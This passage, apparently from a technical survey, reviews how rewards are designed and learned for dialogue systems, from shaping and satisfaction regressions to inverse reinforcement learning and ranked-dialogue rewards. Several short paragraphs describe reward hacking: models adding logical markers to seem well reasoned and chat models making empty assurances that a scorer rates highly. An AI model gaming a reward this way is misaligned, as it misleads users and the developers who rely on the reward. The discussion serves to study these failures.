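Some training methods start several conversations from the same opening, compare their total scores, and give every token in a conversation the same credit. Shaping has no effect in these methods because it lowers all the totals equally. It can make a difference only if training credits each turn for what happens from that turn on. A turn's credit is then the final outcome minus the estimate just before the turn. In the conversation with the bad news, the opening turn gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the turn that rescued the situation gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training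 still moves in the same direction on average, but good estimates make the updates less noisy.

Yang and colleagues also use the term "shaping" for length and format bonuses, but these are meant to change the goal. A developer should therefore judge them by what the best policy under the new total reward would do.

According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models, which score each step, are often better than outcome reward models at picking the best of several solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Outcome scores alone sometimes work better there, and step scores can lead to severe reward hacking because they are noisier. Yang and colleagues warn that every term added to the reward gives the policy something else to exploit. For example, a model may insert transition words and logical markers that make its answer look carefully reasoned when it is not.

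Liu and colleagues study reasoning, where the model writes every step itself. In a conversation, the estimate after each turn also depends on what the user has just said, which probably makes it even noisier. A chat model might learn to assure customers that their problem is almost solved, because the scoring model scores such assurances highly. If the developer adds the estimates directly to the reward, the assurance earns points on every turn. If the developer instead uses them as a potential, the assurance earns points once and loses them when the conversation ends. A scoring model with this flaw can then slow training, but it can't make empty assurances the best policy.

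## Learning the reward from ratings of whole dialogues

Shaping can help a system learn faster, but the main reward stays as the designer wrote it, and callers may not care much about what it measures. NJFun, for example, completed more tasks after training without a significant change in callers' ratings. Callers' ratings could themselves serve as the reward, but training takes hundreds or thousands of calls, and few people will fill in a form after each one. Several researchers therefore collected ratings for a limited number of calls and fitted a model to predict the ratings of other calls.

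### From a questionnaire to a reward

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) learned a reward from ratings of whole dialogues for ELVIS, a telephone service that read people their email. Walker and three colleagues had proposed the four-step method, PARADISE, in 1997 for evaluating dialogue systems. It assumes that a system's main aim is to satisfy its users, and that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and how much time and trouble the call took.

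1. Record many calls and log, for each one, whether the task succeeded and how high the costs were: turns, seconds, misunderstandings, interruptions.
2. Have each user fill in a questionnaire after the call, and add up the answers to get a satisfaction score.
3. Put all the measures on a common scale, then fit a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from the measures. Drop any measure that doesn't help.
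4. Use the fitted formula to score each call, and give the system that score as its reward when the call ends.

The designer still decides what to measure, but the weights now come from data.

For ELVIS, 73 people made 219 calls, each with two errands such as finding out when and where a meeting was. The system chose at random between ways of running the call. It could lead, telling callers what they could say at each step, or wait for them to take the initiative. It also had three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of responding when several messages matched a request. These choices allowed about a million different policies. The regression produced

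$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn} + 0.15\,\text{Reject}$$

Comp is whether the caller reported completing the task, and MRS is the mean recognition score, a measure of how well the system understood the caller. BargeIn is the rate at which callers interrupted, and Reject is the rate at which the system said it had not understood. The formula explained 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction and did about as well on calls left out of the fitting. Neither the number of turns nor the length of the call contributed enough to be included.

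The best policy under this reward was for ELVIS to lead the dialogue and, when several messages matched, to summarise them and start reading the first. Six new users then made 18 calls to a system with this policy.

| Average per call | Training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (total of the survey answers) | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Callers who reported completing the task | 85% | 94% |
| Mean recognition score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
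| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 312 | 369 |

The test callers were more satisfied although their calls were longer. The usual formula of 20 points for success, minus one per turn, would have given the training calls −3 and the test calls −7, so the policy that people liked less would have scored higher. Task completion alone would have been no better as a reward because, as Walker points out, callers could complete their tasks under any of the strategies, so all of them would have earned the same reward.

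The test is weak evidence because it had only six people and the difference barely reached significance (p = 0.047). Recognition has the largest weight in the formula but did not improve, so the formula accounts for little of the rise in satisfaction. The training calls better support the policy's main choice, since satisfaction averaged 28.9 in calls that ELVIS led and 25.0 in the others.

### How far to trust the weights

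With the other measures held equal, the ELVIS formula gives a call a higher score the more often the system says it has not understood the caller. This is surprising, since callers presumably dislike these rejections. The recognition score already counts rejections against the system, so the positive weight may only correct for that overlap, or callers may prefer a rejection to a wrong guess. A regression weight describes which measures went together in the recorded calls, but once the formula becomes a reward, training raises any measure with a positive weight. A system that could choose when to say it has not understood might then say so too often. ELVIS avoided this problem because it handled rejections in a fixed way.

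The questionnaire also affects the weights. Walker's survey asked whether the synthetic voice was easy to understand and whether the system was slow to reply. Dialogue strategy has little influence on either, but both answers counted towards the score the formula had to predict.

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, chose a narrower target, the average of two answers about how easy the task was. They were designing a music player for cars and had no working system to record, so six hidden people played the part of the system while 21 participants used a driving simulator. The regression gave

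$$\text{Task ease} = -20.2\,\text{turns} + 11.8\,\text{completion} + 8.7\,\text{presentation}$$

The last term scores how the system presents search results, and Rieser and Lemon also fitted it to users' ratings. A list on the screen scored highest at about 15 songs, while reading songs aloud scored below zero for four or more songs.

This formula explained only 12 per cent of the variation in ratings, after adjustment for the number of terms, so its typical error was only about 6 per cent smaller than that of guessing the average rating every time. Yet in 204 dialogues with 17 new people, users rated tasks as easier with the policy trained on it than with a policy that imitated the average hidden operator (5.51 against 4.78), and they were more willing to use it in future. The trained policy showed about 9 songs at a time, compared with 52 for the imitating policy. Even a rough formula could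 correct the long lists because they were such an obvious fault in a system for drivers.

A rough formula is less reliable for finer trade-offs. Rieser and Lemon refitted the regression to the ratings from the new dialogues, once for each policy. Longer dialogues still lowered the predicted rating and better presentation still raised it, so they call the reward relatively stable. But the weight on presentation rose from less than half the weight on length to about one and a half times that weight in both new formulas. Completion dropped out because almost everyone completed the tasks. The shift is understandable, since the conditions had also changed from spoken German with artificial recognition errors to typed English. But the ratio between the weights determines how many turns a policy will use for a better presentation, and a designer with only the first set of ratings would have had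 the wrong ratio for the finished system.

Larsen made a more general objection in 2003, that neither theory nor experiment supports the assumption that satisfaction is a weighted sum, and El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin repeat it in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (2012). In a weighted sum, the tenth misunderstanding lowers satisfaction by as much as the first, but a real caller may forgive one and hang up after three. The formula also requires information about whether the task succeeded, which a live system often can't determine.

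### Turning one score into many rewards

El Asri and colleagues proposed replacing the hand-written reward formula with expert ratings. Experts give each recorded call a single score between −1 and 1, and a program uses these scores to work out a reward for every step.

Their first method estimates a value V(s) for each state, which at its simplest is the average score of the recorded calls that passed through it. The reward for moving from one state to the next is the change in value, and the system also receives the value of the opening state at the start. Without a discount, the rewards in a call of T steps add up to

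$$V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T)$$

A service that books technician visits might have expert ratings that average 0.2 across all calls, 0.4 across calls that reach the offer of a date, and 0.7 across calls that end in a booking. A call that ends in a booking then receives a reward of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. An expert may have rated one such call 0.9 for its efficiency and another 0.5 because it dragged on, but both receive 0.7, so the reward doesn't train the system to favor the efficient one.

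The step rewards have the form of potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that comes with shaping doesn't apply, because there is no main reward and the final state's value isn't zero. If El Asri and colleagues had set that value to zero, every call would have had the same return and there would have been nothing to learn. Because they kept it, the system learns to end calls in the kind of state where past calls scored well on average, which is a different goal from getting a high score. They acknowledge that the return depends only on the final state, and that the method works only if that state is a good guide to the score.

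The designer therefore has to define the states so that good and bad calls end in different ones. El Asri and colleagues tried the method on 740 calls to a real appointment service, using scores from the callers instead of experts. The returns for calls in which the caller hung up were badly wrong until the researchers added a separate state for hang-ups. Their state for a completed booking also included calls in which the caller had accepted a different appointment from the one they were supposed to make. Those callers gave low scores, so the returns were too high for their calls and too low for correct bookings. The average gap between a call's return and its score was 0.31.

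Their second method looks for one reward per transition, chosen so that the total for each call comes as close as possible to its score:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w_{(s_t,\,s_{t+1})} - P_l\Big)^2$$

Here P_l is the score of call l, and w holds the reward for each transition. The average gap was slightly smaller, at 0.29. The total reward now depends on the steps in a call as well as how it ends, so an efficient booking can score more than a slow one. However, if a transition that the system can repeat has a positive reward, the system can collect that reward repeatedly, as with the bonus for confirmations. El Asri and colleagues found that steps within a call mostly had negative or small rewards, which makes this less likely.

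*Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) compares both methods with a single reward at the end of the call. This time a hand-written formula scored simulated restaurant dialogues, mainly for getting the slots right, with a very small penalty for each turn. After 600 training dialogues, the policy trained on changes in state value averaged 0.13, the one trained on transition rewards 0.06, and the one trained on the final score 0.01. The margins of error were about 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain.

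The sum above shows that the step rewards can change the best policy, although the 2013 paper describes them as leaving it unchanged. The policies also behaved differently, since the one trained on changes in state value confirmed all three slots and took 11.6 turns, while the one trained on the final score confirmed 0.8 slots and took 8.6. The states recorded how many slots were empty, filled or confirmed, but not how many turns had passed, so a return that depends on the final state favours confirming everything however long it takes. This did no harm because the penalty for turns was so small.

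### Rewarding the quality of the interaction

*Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced task success with an estimate of *interaction quality*. Three experts had listened to 200 recorded calls to a bus information line and, after every turn, rated how well the call had gone so far, from 5 (satisfied) down to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). The label was the median of the three ratings. Experts rated the calls because callers' own ratings vary widely.

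A statistical model then learned to predict the rating from 16 measures, such as the recogniser's confidence, the number of turns, and whether the system had just repeated a question. None of them concerns buses or the caller's goal, so the same model can score calls about restaurants or laptops. If iq is the predicted rating at the end of a call of T turns, the reward is

$$R = 5\,(iq - 1) - T$$

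The best rating is worth 20 points, like success in the usual formula, and each step on the scale is worth five turns. The designer chose that rate, and the raters decided only what counts as a 3 or a 4.

Ultes and colleagues trained policies with each of the two rewards on six simulated tasks. The table shows averages over the six tasks at three rates of simulated misunderstanding.

| Misunderstandings | Trained on | Task success | Estimated quality | Turns |
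|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | success | 93.2% | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 0% | quality | 92.5% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 15% | success | 73.0% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 15% | quality | 70.7% | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 30% | success | 59.5% | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| 30% | quality | 55.2% | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Training for dialogue quality barely lowered the success rate when the system interpreted all user input correctly, but lowered it by about four percentage points when the system misinterpreted 30 per cent of the input. The gains in quality are unsurprising because the same model supplied the reward and measured quality.

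The model cannot distinguish the right restaurant from the wrong one, but it does count turns and repeated questions. Both increase when a user objects to the wrong restaurant, as users usually do, which helps explain why success held up. Noise makes these signals less reliable, because a successful call full of misunderstandings looks much like a failed one. Ultes and colleagues suggest that this is why success suffered in noisy conditions.

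They then trained policies with people recruited online. Success was the same under both rewards, and callers' own satisfaction was slightly higher with the quality reward. The policy trained on quality also repeated itself less. In one successful call, a system trained on success asked for the price range three times, and the model rated the call 1. A third policy, trained directly on callers' satisfaction ratings, did slightly better still on satisfaction, with similar success. For a simple task with callers willing to answer, estimating satisfaction had no advantage over asking callers to rate it.

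An earlier simulation with the bus service had shown a difference in the same direction. Ultes, Miehle and Minker, in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, gave 20 points for any call with an estimated quality of at least 4. The policy trained with this reward succeeded in 56.3 per cent of calls, compared with 45.4 per cent for the policy rewarded for success, but the difference was not significant. Average quality was low under both policies, at 2.0 with the quality reward and 1.5 with the success reward.

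The reward can be no more accurate than the model that predicts the ratings. The first version of this model appeared to pick the correct rating 55 per cent of the time, averaged over the five ratings, compared with 69 per cent for a human rater. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) found that this test had been too easy, because turns from the same call could appear in both the training and test data. On calls left out of training, the figure was 44 per cent. A neural network that processed the turns in order reached 54 per cent, and was within one point of the experts' rating 94 per cent of the time.

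The new, better model reduced the loss of success. At 30 per cent misunderstandings, policies rewarded for success succeeded in 83 per cent of simulated calls, those rewarded by the old model in 81 per cent, and those rewarded by the new model in 82 per cent. At 15 per cent misunderstandings, the figures were 92, 89 and 91 per cent. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) uses networks that represent the meaning of what people say instead of counting events, and reports a large improvement in task success when these networks supply the reward.

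### When only the user knows the goal

Many designers still want to use task success as the reward, since a pleasant call that finds no restaurant is of little use. But a program can check success only if it knows the user's goal, so outside simulations designers need paid testers with assigned tasks.

Even with paid testers, the program's verdict and the tester's often differ. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a tester who had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system named one and gave the number. The tester forgot about the address, said goodbye and reported a success, but the program recorded a failure. The system had answered every question correctly, so training on the program's verdict would penalise it for the tester's forgetting.

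Testers' answers can be unreliable, because some testers are careless and some worry that reporting a failure will affect their pay. Ordinary callers may be too polite to complain, or may hang up without giving a rating once they have what they want. Thumbs-up buttons in chat products have a similar problem, since they collect ratings only from the users who press them.

One precaution is to train only on calls where the two verdicts agree, but this wastes data. It took about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones in the 2016 experiments, and about 850 in a later comparison. The filter also removes calls in which the tester was content with less than the full task. It still requires an assigned goal, so it can't be used with ordinary callers.

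### Predicting success from simulated calls

Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, describe a way to train a dialogue system without the goal. As in their work on shaping, they trained a recurrent neural network on simulated restaurant calls that a program had scored. Such a network reads a call turn by turn and keeps a running summary. This time it predicted whether a call had succeeded, using only what the system could observe, and its prediction replaced the main reward instead of supplying a potential. In live training, a call earned 20 points if the predicted probability of success was above one half.

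With 500 live calls, this produced policies about as good as those trained only on calls where the verdicts agreed, which had required 850 calls. The network did not need the tester's goal or opinion, and it could use every call.

The method needed a simulator, and simulated failures look different from real ones. The simulated users mostly persisted until the limit of 30 turns, so short calls had usually succeeded and very long ones had failed. Real callers gave up after any number of turns, often when the system contradicted itself. A network trained on the simulated calls could misclassify a caller who left early in frustration as one who had quickly found a restaurant.

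### Asking only when unsure

The alternative is to learn from real callers' answers but ask for fewer of them. Su and colleagues trained a model of success alongside the policy, starting with no ratings. After each call, the system follows these steps:

1. A network compresses the call into 64 numbers, written as d. It had learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls by trying to reconstruct each call from its 64 numbers, so those calls needed no ratings.
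2. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and also gives its own uncertainty, estimates the chance that the call succeeded.
3. If the estimate is close to 0 or 1, the system uses it to decide whether the call earns the 20 points. Otherwise it asks the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer sets the reward and also updates the model.

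The similarity between two calls is

$$k(d,d') = p^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big) + \sigma_n^2\,\mathbb{1}[d=d']$$

The first term is large when the two calls have similar numbers. Its maximum size depends on p, and l controls how quickly it shrinks as the numbers differ. The second term applies only when a call is compared with itself. It represents the part of an answer that similar calls do not share, such as a slip or a careless click. The larger this term is, the less one odd answer can change the predictions for similar calls.

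For a new call, the process gives a score with mean μ and variance σ², and the estimated chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \Pr\!\Big(Z < \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\Big)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. A call with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 gets an estimate of 0.91. If the call is unlike anything seen before and σ is 2, the same mean gives only 0.75. After the first 50 calls the system asked whenever the estimate lay between 0.15 and 0.85, so it would put the question to the second caller and not to the first.

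In 850 calls, each policy asked about 150 callers for a rating and did not ask the other 700 or so. The table compares success rates, with standard errors, over two periods of training.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Only calls where both verdicts agree | 85.0 ± 2.1% | |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0 ± 1.8% | |
| Every caller's answer | 90.7 ± 1.7% | 87.1 ± 1.0% |
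| Gaussian process with selective questions | 91.7 ± 1.6% | 90.9 ± 0.9% |

The last three did not differ significantly in the first stretch. In the second, the Gaussian process was significantly better than asking everyone. Su and colleagues think this is because the Gaussian process allows for errors in the answers. If so, asking more people made the reward worse, since each wrong answer was used directly in training. But the success rates also come from callers' answers, so they contain some of the same errors.

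Nearly all of the model's own mistakes were failed calls that it scored as successes. Among the calls it scored without using the caller's answer, callers had reported 204 failures, and the model identified only 52 per cent of them. The system therefore received 20 points for roughly 100 failed calls. These made up only about 5 per cent of the calls scored this way, and the policies still performed well. But a system that asks callers only when the model's estimate is uncertain will not discover a kind of failure that the model scores as a success with high confidence. If training made such failures more common, the system would keep rewarding them. Asking a small random sample of callers, whatever the estimate, would be a simple check.

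### The choices that remain

The output of both success models still goes into the old formula. It is a better estimate of whether the call succeeded, but the designer still sets how many turns a success is worth. Su and colleagues concede that a reward focused on task success may be too simple for many commercial services.

The wording of the rating question also affects what the policy learns. Su and colleagues chose "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" because it directs attention away from how the system conducted the dialogue. Callers who are asked how satisfied they are will also take repeated questions into account, and a policy trained on their answers will avoid repeating questions.

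*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), an Amazon study, suggests that expert ratings are a fairly good substitute for users' own ratings. Under a new rating scheme covering 26 kinds of task, annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with one another and 0.76 with users' ratings. Close agreement among raters therefore does not guarantee equally close agreement with users, and a policy trained on the raters' scores would learn any consistent differences between their judgments and those of users.

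A language model can now rate a whole transcript, which could replace the survey, the experts and the list of measures. The designer would then have to write down what makes a good call, and training would favour any calls that the model overrates, as it did with the weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on medical rubrics. The caller's goal would also remain hidden, because in a transcript a caller who politely accepts an appointment on the wrong day can look exactly like one who wanted that day.

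## Inferring the reward from example dialogues

It takes effort to rate calls, and a single rating reveals little about any one turn. Recordings of skilled operators contain some of the same information without a questionnaire. An operator who reads back a card number but not a first name treats a wrong card number as worse than a wrong name. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward behind such choices. It assumes that the recorded behaviour is good, looks for a reward function under which that behaviour scores well, and then trains a policy on that reward.

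Copying the operators directly would be simpler, but a reward may carry over to situations that the recordings don't cover. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) give this as one advantage in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and add that a system with a reward can keep improving after the recordings run out. They credit Pieraccini, who had helped design the date system, and Paek, the critic of hand-written rewards, with proposing in 2008 that the method be applied to recorded human conversations.

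### Many rewards fit the same calls

Suppose an operator always reads back the caller's choice of food, which takes one turn and raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The operator never reads it back twice, because a second check would add only two percentage points. If each turn subtracts one point of reward, a success must be worth more than 10 points and less than 50, and the recordings can't narrow the range further.

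Any value in that range works for calls like the recorded ones. But if a new recogniser reduces the benefit of the first check to five percentage points, a system with a success reward of 15 should drop the check, while one with a reward of 40 should keep it. The ambiguity therefore matters most in new situations, which are the reason for inferring a reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes two reasons why example dialogues don't determine the operator's reward. A reward that gives every action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, including the operator's, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that the best policies also can't reveal whether a reward includes potential-based shaping.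 More recordings would not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

A common way to choose among the candidates is to assume that people produce better dialogues more often, but not always:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

τ is a whole dialogue, R(τ) is its return, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible dialogues. A dialogue with a return one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. This model rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make nonsense as likely as good service. It also fixes the reward's scale, because larger rewards imply more consistent operators. The ambiguity from shaping remains, because a potential that ends at zero lowers every return equally and dividing by Z cancels the change.

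### Human operators as models

Operators usually mishear callers much less often than a speech recogniser does, so they have less reason to check what a caller said. If a one-turn check would raise an operator's chance of success by only one percentage point, skipping it makes sense if a success is worth less than 100 turns. A developer who assumed that the operator misheard as often as the recogniser might put the benefit of the check at ten points, and conclude from the skipped checks that a success was worth less than ten turns. A system trained on that reward would do too little to catch recognition errors, which the operator rarely made.

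El Asri and colleagues describe a remedy that Boularias and colleagues tried in 2010, in which a hidden operator ran the dialogue from the recogniser's noisy output instead of listening to the caller. The operator then faces the same uncertainty as the system about what the caller said. But such sessions are expensive, and people may not be good at an unfamiliar job, as the long song lists from Rieser and Lemon's hidden operators suggest. For some choices, there is also no expert to learn from. El Asri and colleagues give the example of choosing between speech styles, where only results from many calls can show which is better.

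Standard methods need many expert calls, and some also need calls in which someone acts at random, to show how callers respond to unusual moves. El Asri, Geist and colleagues point out that people find it hard to act randomly, especially with another person on the line. They preferred to have experts score existing calls of any quality and to fit rewards to those scores, as in their earlier work on the appointment service. If the scores are noisy sums of rewards for individual steps, the squared error of the fitted rewards is roughly inversely proportional to the number of scored calls.

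### Training a reward and a policy together

MultiWOZ is a collection of typed conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains, so it avoids mishearing. Its tasks are harder than the restaurant call in other ways. A user might ask for a cheap five-star hotel, learn that there isn't one, settle for four stars, ask for parking, and then want somewhere to eat nearby.

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, inferred a reward from these conversations while training a policy on it. The policy chose dialogue acts, such as telling the user what food a restaurant serves, and could combine several in one turn. A second network, the reward estimator, gave a number f(s, a) to each act a in state s. After some initial imitation training, they repeated four steps:

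1. Draw a sample of human conversations.
2. Let the policy talk with a simulated user.
3. Adjust the estimator to score the human operators' choices higher and the policy's choices lower.
4. Score the policy's choices with the new estimator and adjust the policy to raise its scores.

The estimator's objective is the gap between the two average scores, and the policy's objective is its own score plus a bonus for variety:

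$$J_f = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s,a)]$$

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\big(f(s_k,a_k) - \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\big)\Big]$$

The logarithm favours acts that the policy does not always choose, which discourages the policy from settling on one act where several would do. If the policy behaved exactly like the human operators, the gap would be zero whatever the estimator did, and the estimator would have nothing left to learn. The reward is therefore for acting as a human operator would at that point, and it contains no explicit term for success.

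Takanobu and colleagues also split the estimator into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping. The split is meant to let h capture the part of the reward that only guides learning, so that g is more likely to still work in new situations.

The comparison used a hand-written reward of 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. A question was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.8 percentage points, so this reward did little to encourage rushing. Unlike the learned reward, it also had access to the simulated user's real goal. The table compares policies trained with the same learning algorithm. "Requested information" is an F1 score, which falls if the system leaves out answers or adds details the user didn't ask for.

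| Reward | Turns | Requested information | Bookings that fit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 9.8 | 83.3% | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Learned, all given at the end | 7.5 | 88.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| Learned, given every turn | 7.6 | 95.0% | 83.9% | 86.5% |
| Human conversations | 7.4 | 66.9% | 95.3% | 75.0% |

Giving the learned reward only at the end of the dialogue raised success by 17 percentage points over the hand-written reward, and spreading it over the turns added another 10, so earlier feedback explains only part of the gain. However, Takanobu and colleagues did not test a hand-written reward for progress at each turn, which would have been a stronger baseline.

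The policy was trained to resemble people, yet it succeeded more often than they did. One likely reason is that the human users sometimes forgot to ask for everything in their assigned task, whereas the simulated user worked through a list. The human operators were still clearly better at bookings.

The large advantage also depended on that one simulator, which was used for both training and testing. With a second simulator, a neural network trained on the conversations, the learned reward led to success in 19.7 per cent of dialogues and the hand-written one in 18.3 per cent. Takanobu and colleagues blame the second simulator, which often gave unreasonable responses. They may be right, but the main result still has little support outside the first simulator.

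### Why the alternation is unstable

In this kind of training, called *adversarial training*, each network's task changes whenever the other improves. If the estimator becomes too good at recognising the policy's choices, it may give nearly all of them the same low score, so the scores no longer distinguish better choices from worse ones. If the policy finds a few acts that the estimator scores highly, it may repeat them and abandon the rest, a failure called *mode collapse*. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) warned that systems that write their own sentences may produce nonsense when the network that tells human from machine dialogue is poor.

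In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the method of Takanobu and colleagues in a setting where the policy chose one of 300 actions each turn. Its success rate levelled off at about 81 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for policies trained with the hand-written reward. The learned signal did harm, since the same training schedule worked better with only its imitation steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the original setting was easier, partly because a policy that can combine several acts in a turn can raise its success rate by saying more.

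In the first step of their two-step alternative, they trained a network D to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from a human conversation. D learned to tell real pairs from three kinds of false ones: new pairs from a generator network, older generated pairs kept in a store of 10,000, and real states paired with the wrong action. The generator could learn directly from D's errors because its output was continuous, with each state compressed from 392 yes-or-no entries to 64 numbers.

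Second, they discarded the generator, froze D, and trained a new policy on

$$r = r_{\text{written}} + \log D(s,a)$$

An action that D rates at 0.9 loses 0.1 points, and one that it rates at 0.1 loses 2.3. Because D's ratings no longer change, the rewards stored with old experience stay valid, so the policy can be trained with methods that reuse that experience, such as DQN.

The designer still sets the main goal through the hand-written reward, which remains 80 points for success and −40 for failure. The term learned from human conversations adds guidance during the dialogue. It isn't potential-based, so it can change the best policy, but probably not by much. Ten turns at a rating of 0.5 lose about 7 points, while success and failure are 120 points apart.

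With DQN, adding the learned term raised success from 87.0 to 98.5 per cent and shortened dialogues from 15.0 to 11.0 turns. A learned term trained without any hotel conversations still helped on hotel tasks. These results come from eight runs of each method, but all with the same simulated user. A disadvantage of freezing D is that it will go on rewarding a trick that the policy has found, whereas an estimator that keeps training can learn to reject it.

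### Learning from ranked dialogues

If the reward is for resembling the recorded operators, it gives the policy no reason to improve on them. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, wanted a reward that explains why one dialogue is better than another, which could in principle favour dialogues better than any in the data. They ordered MultiWOZ dialogues of equal length by the field's usual summary figure, the Combined Score:

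$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Inform} + \text{Success}) + \text{BLEU}$$

Inform measures whether the system offered something suitable, Success whether it gave all the requested information, and BLEU how closely its wording matched the human operator's. A network then gave each turn a reward between 0 and 1, and training adjusted the network so that each dialogue's total reward, J, reflected its place in the order.

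They tried two losses. RewardNet compares shares of the total:

$$\ell_{\text{Net}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i}{\sum_k S_k}\,\log\frac{\Phi(J_i)}{\sum_k \Phi(J_k)}$$

Φ is a function that keeps the values positive and in the same order, such as a power or an exponential. If three dialogues score 120, 70 and 30, the network learns to give them about 55, 32 and 14 per cent of the total after applying Φ. RewardMLE uses only the order, with the best dialogue first:

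$$\ell_{\text{MLE}} = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(J_i)}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}\Phi(J_k)}$$

Each factor is the probability of picking the best of the dialogues that remain. With an exponential Φ, totals of 4, 3 and 2 give the correct order a probability of 0.49, while totals of 2, 3 and 4 give it 0.02. When dialogues are ranked two at a time, this becomes the pairwise preference model that developers use for chat assistants.

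Policy training took place entirely on recorded conversations, without a simulator. For the part of the model that writes replies, the loss was

$$\ell = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(o,a,g)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[R(o,a,g)\log\pi(a \mid h)\big]$$

where R is the learned reward for reply a, given the current observation o and the user's goal g, and h is the conversation so far. The second term is imitation with unequal weights. A recorded reply with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The first term encourages the model to write new replies that the reward network scores highly, and α sets its strength. Feng and colleagues set the discount to zero, so training credits a reply only with its own reward and ignores later turns. Any long-term value of a question has to be in the reward for that question already.

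The best version raised the Combined Score to 106.8, from 97.8 for the imitation-trained system it was based on. An earlier method that compared dialogues in pairs had reached 104.8, so comparing larger groups accounted for only about two of the nine points. The improvement over pairs appeared in all five training runs.

### What the ranking taught

The Combined Score both ranked the dialogues and measured the result. Nobody asked users which dialogues they preferred. The network learned to predict the score from this hand-written formula and divide it among the turns, which is useful because the formula can only score a finished dialogue and training requires a signal for each reply. But the formula still sets the goal of training, and its design is open to question. It counts one point of BLEU as much as two percentage points of success, a choice as debatable as any penalty per turn, and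 it lowers the score of a good reply that differs from what the human operator wrote.

Because RewardMLE relies on the order of the scores, it is somewhat protected against small errors in them, but not against a formula that consistently ranks the wrong dialogue first. The method would learn something about what people want only if human rankings replaced the formula, which would require no change to the losses.

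If the main benefit is a signal at every step, a designer may be able to write one directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, did so with the labels in the data. Their reward grows during a reply as the model records more of the user's requirements correctly and supplies more of the requested information:

$$R = \frac{n_u\,e^{-\alpha m_u} + n_g\,e^{-\beta m_g}}{N_u + N_g}$$

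N_u is the number of requirements in the turn, n_u the number the model has recorded correctly, and m_u the share still missing. The terms with g are the equivalents for requested information, and α and β set the penalty for missing items. Suppose a user gives three requirements and asks for two facts, and the model gets two of the requirements and one of the facts right. With α = β = 1, the reward is 0.41, compared with 1 for a complete turn.

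The formula penalises only missing items, so a reply that listed every detail in the database would earn the full reward for requested information. A separate penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model makes such replies less likely.

| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: imitation only | 84.9 | 74.9 | 17.9 | 97.8 |
| Feng and colleagues: with learned reward | 92.6 | 84.3 | 18.4 | 106.8 |
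| Du and colleagues: imitation only | 86.0 | 81.8 | 17.2 | 101.1 |
| Du and colleagues: with hand-written reward | 96.1 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 111.5 |

The hand-written reward added 10.4 points to its starting system and the learned one added 9.0. The systems used different language models, so this doesn't show that the hand-written reward is better. With a smaller model, Du and colleagues scored 106.9, almost the same as Feng and colleagues. But the comparison gives little reason to think that these tasks required a learned reward. SPACE-3, which relied on extra training on other dialogue collections instead of reinforcement learning, scored 111.0.

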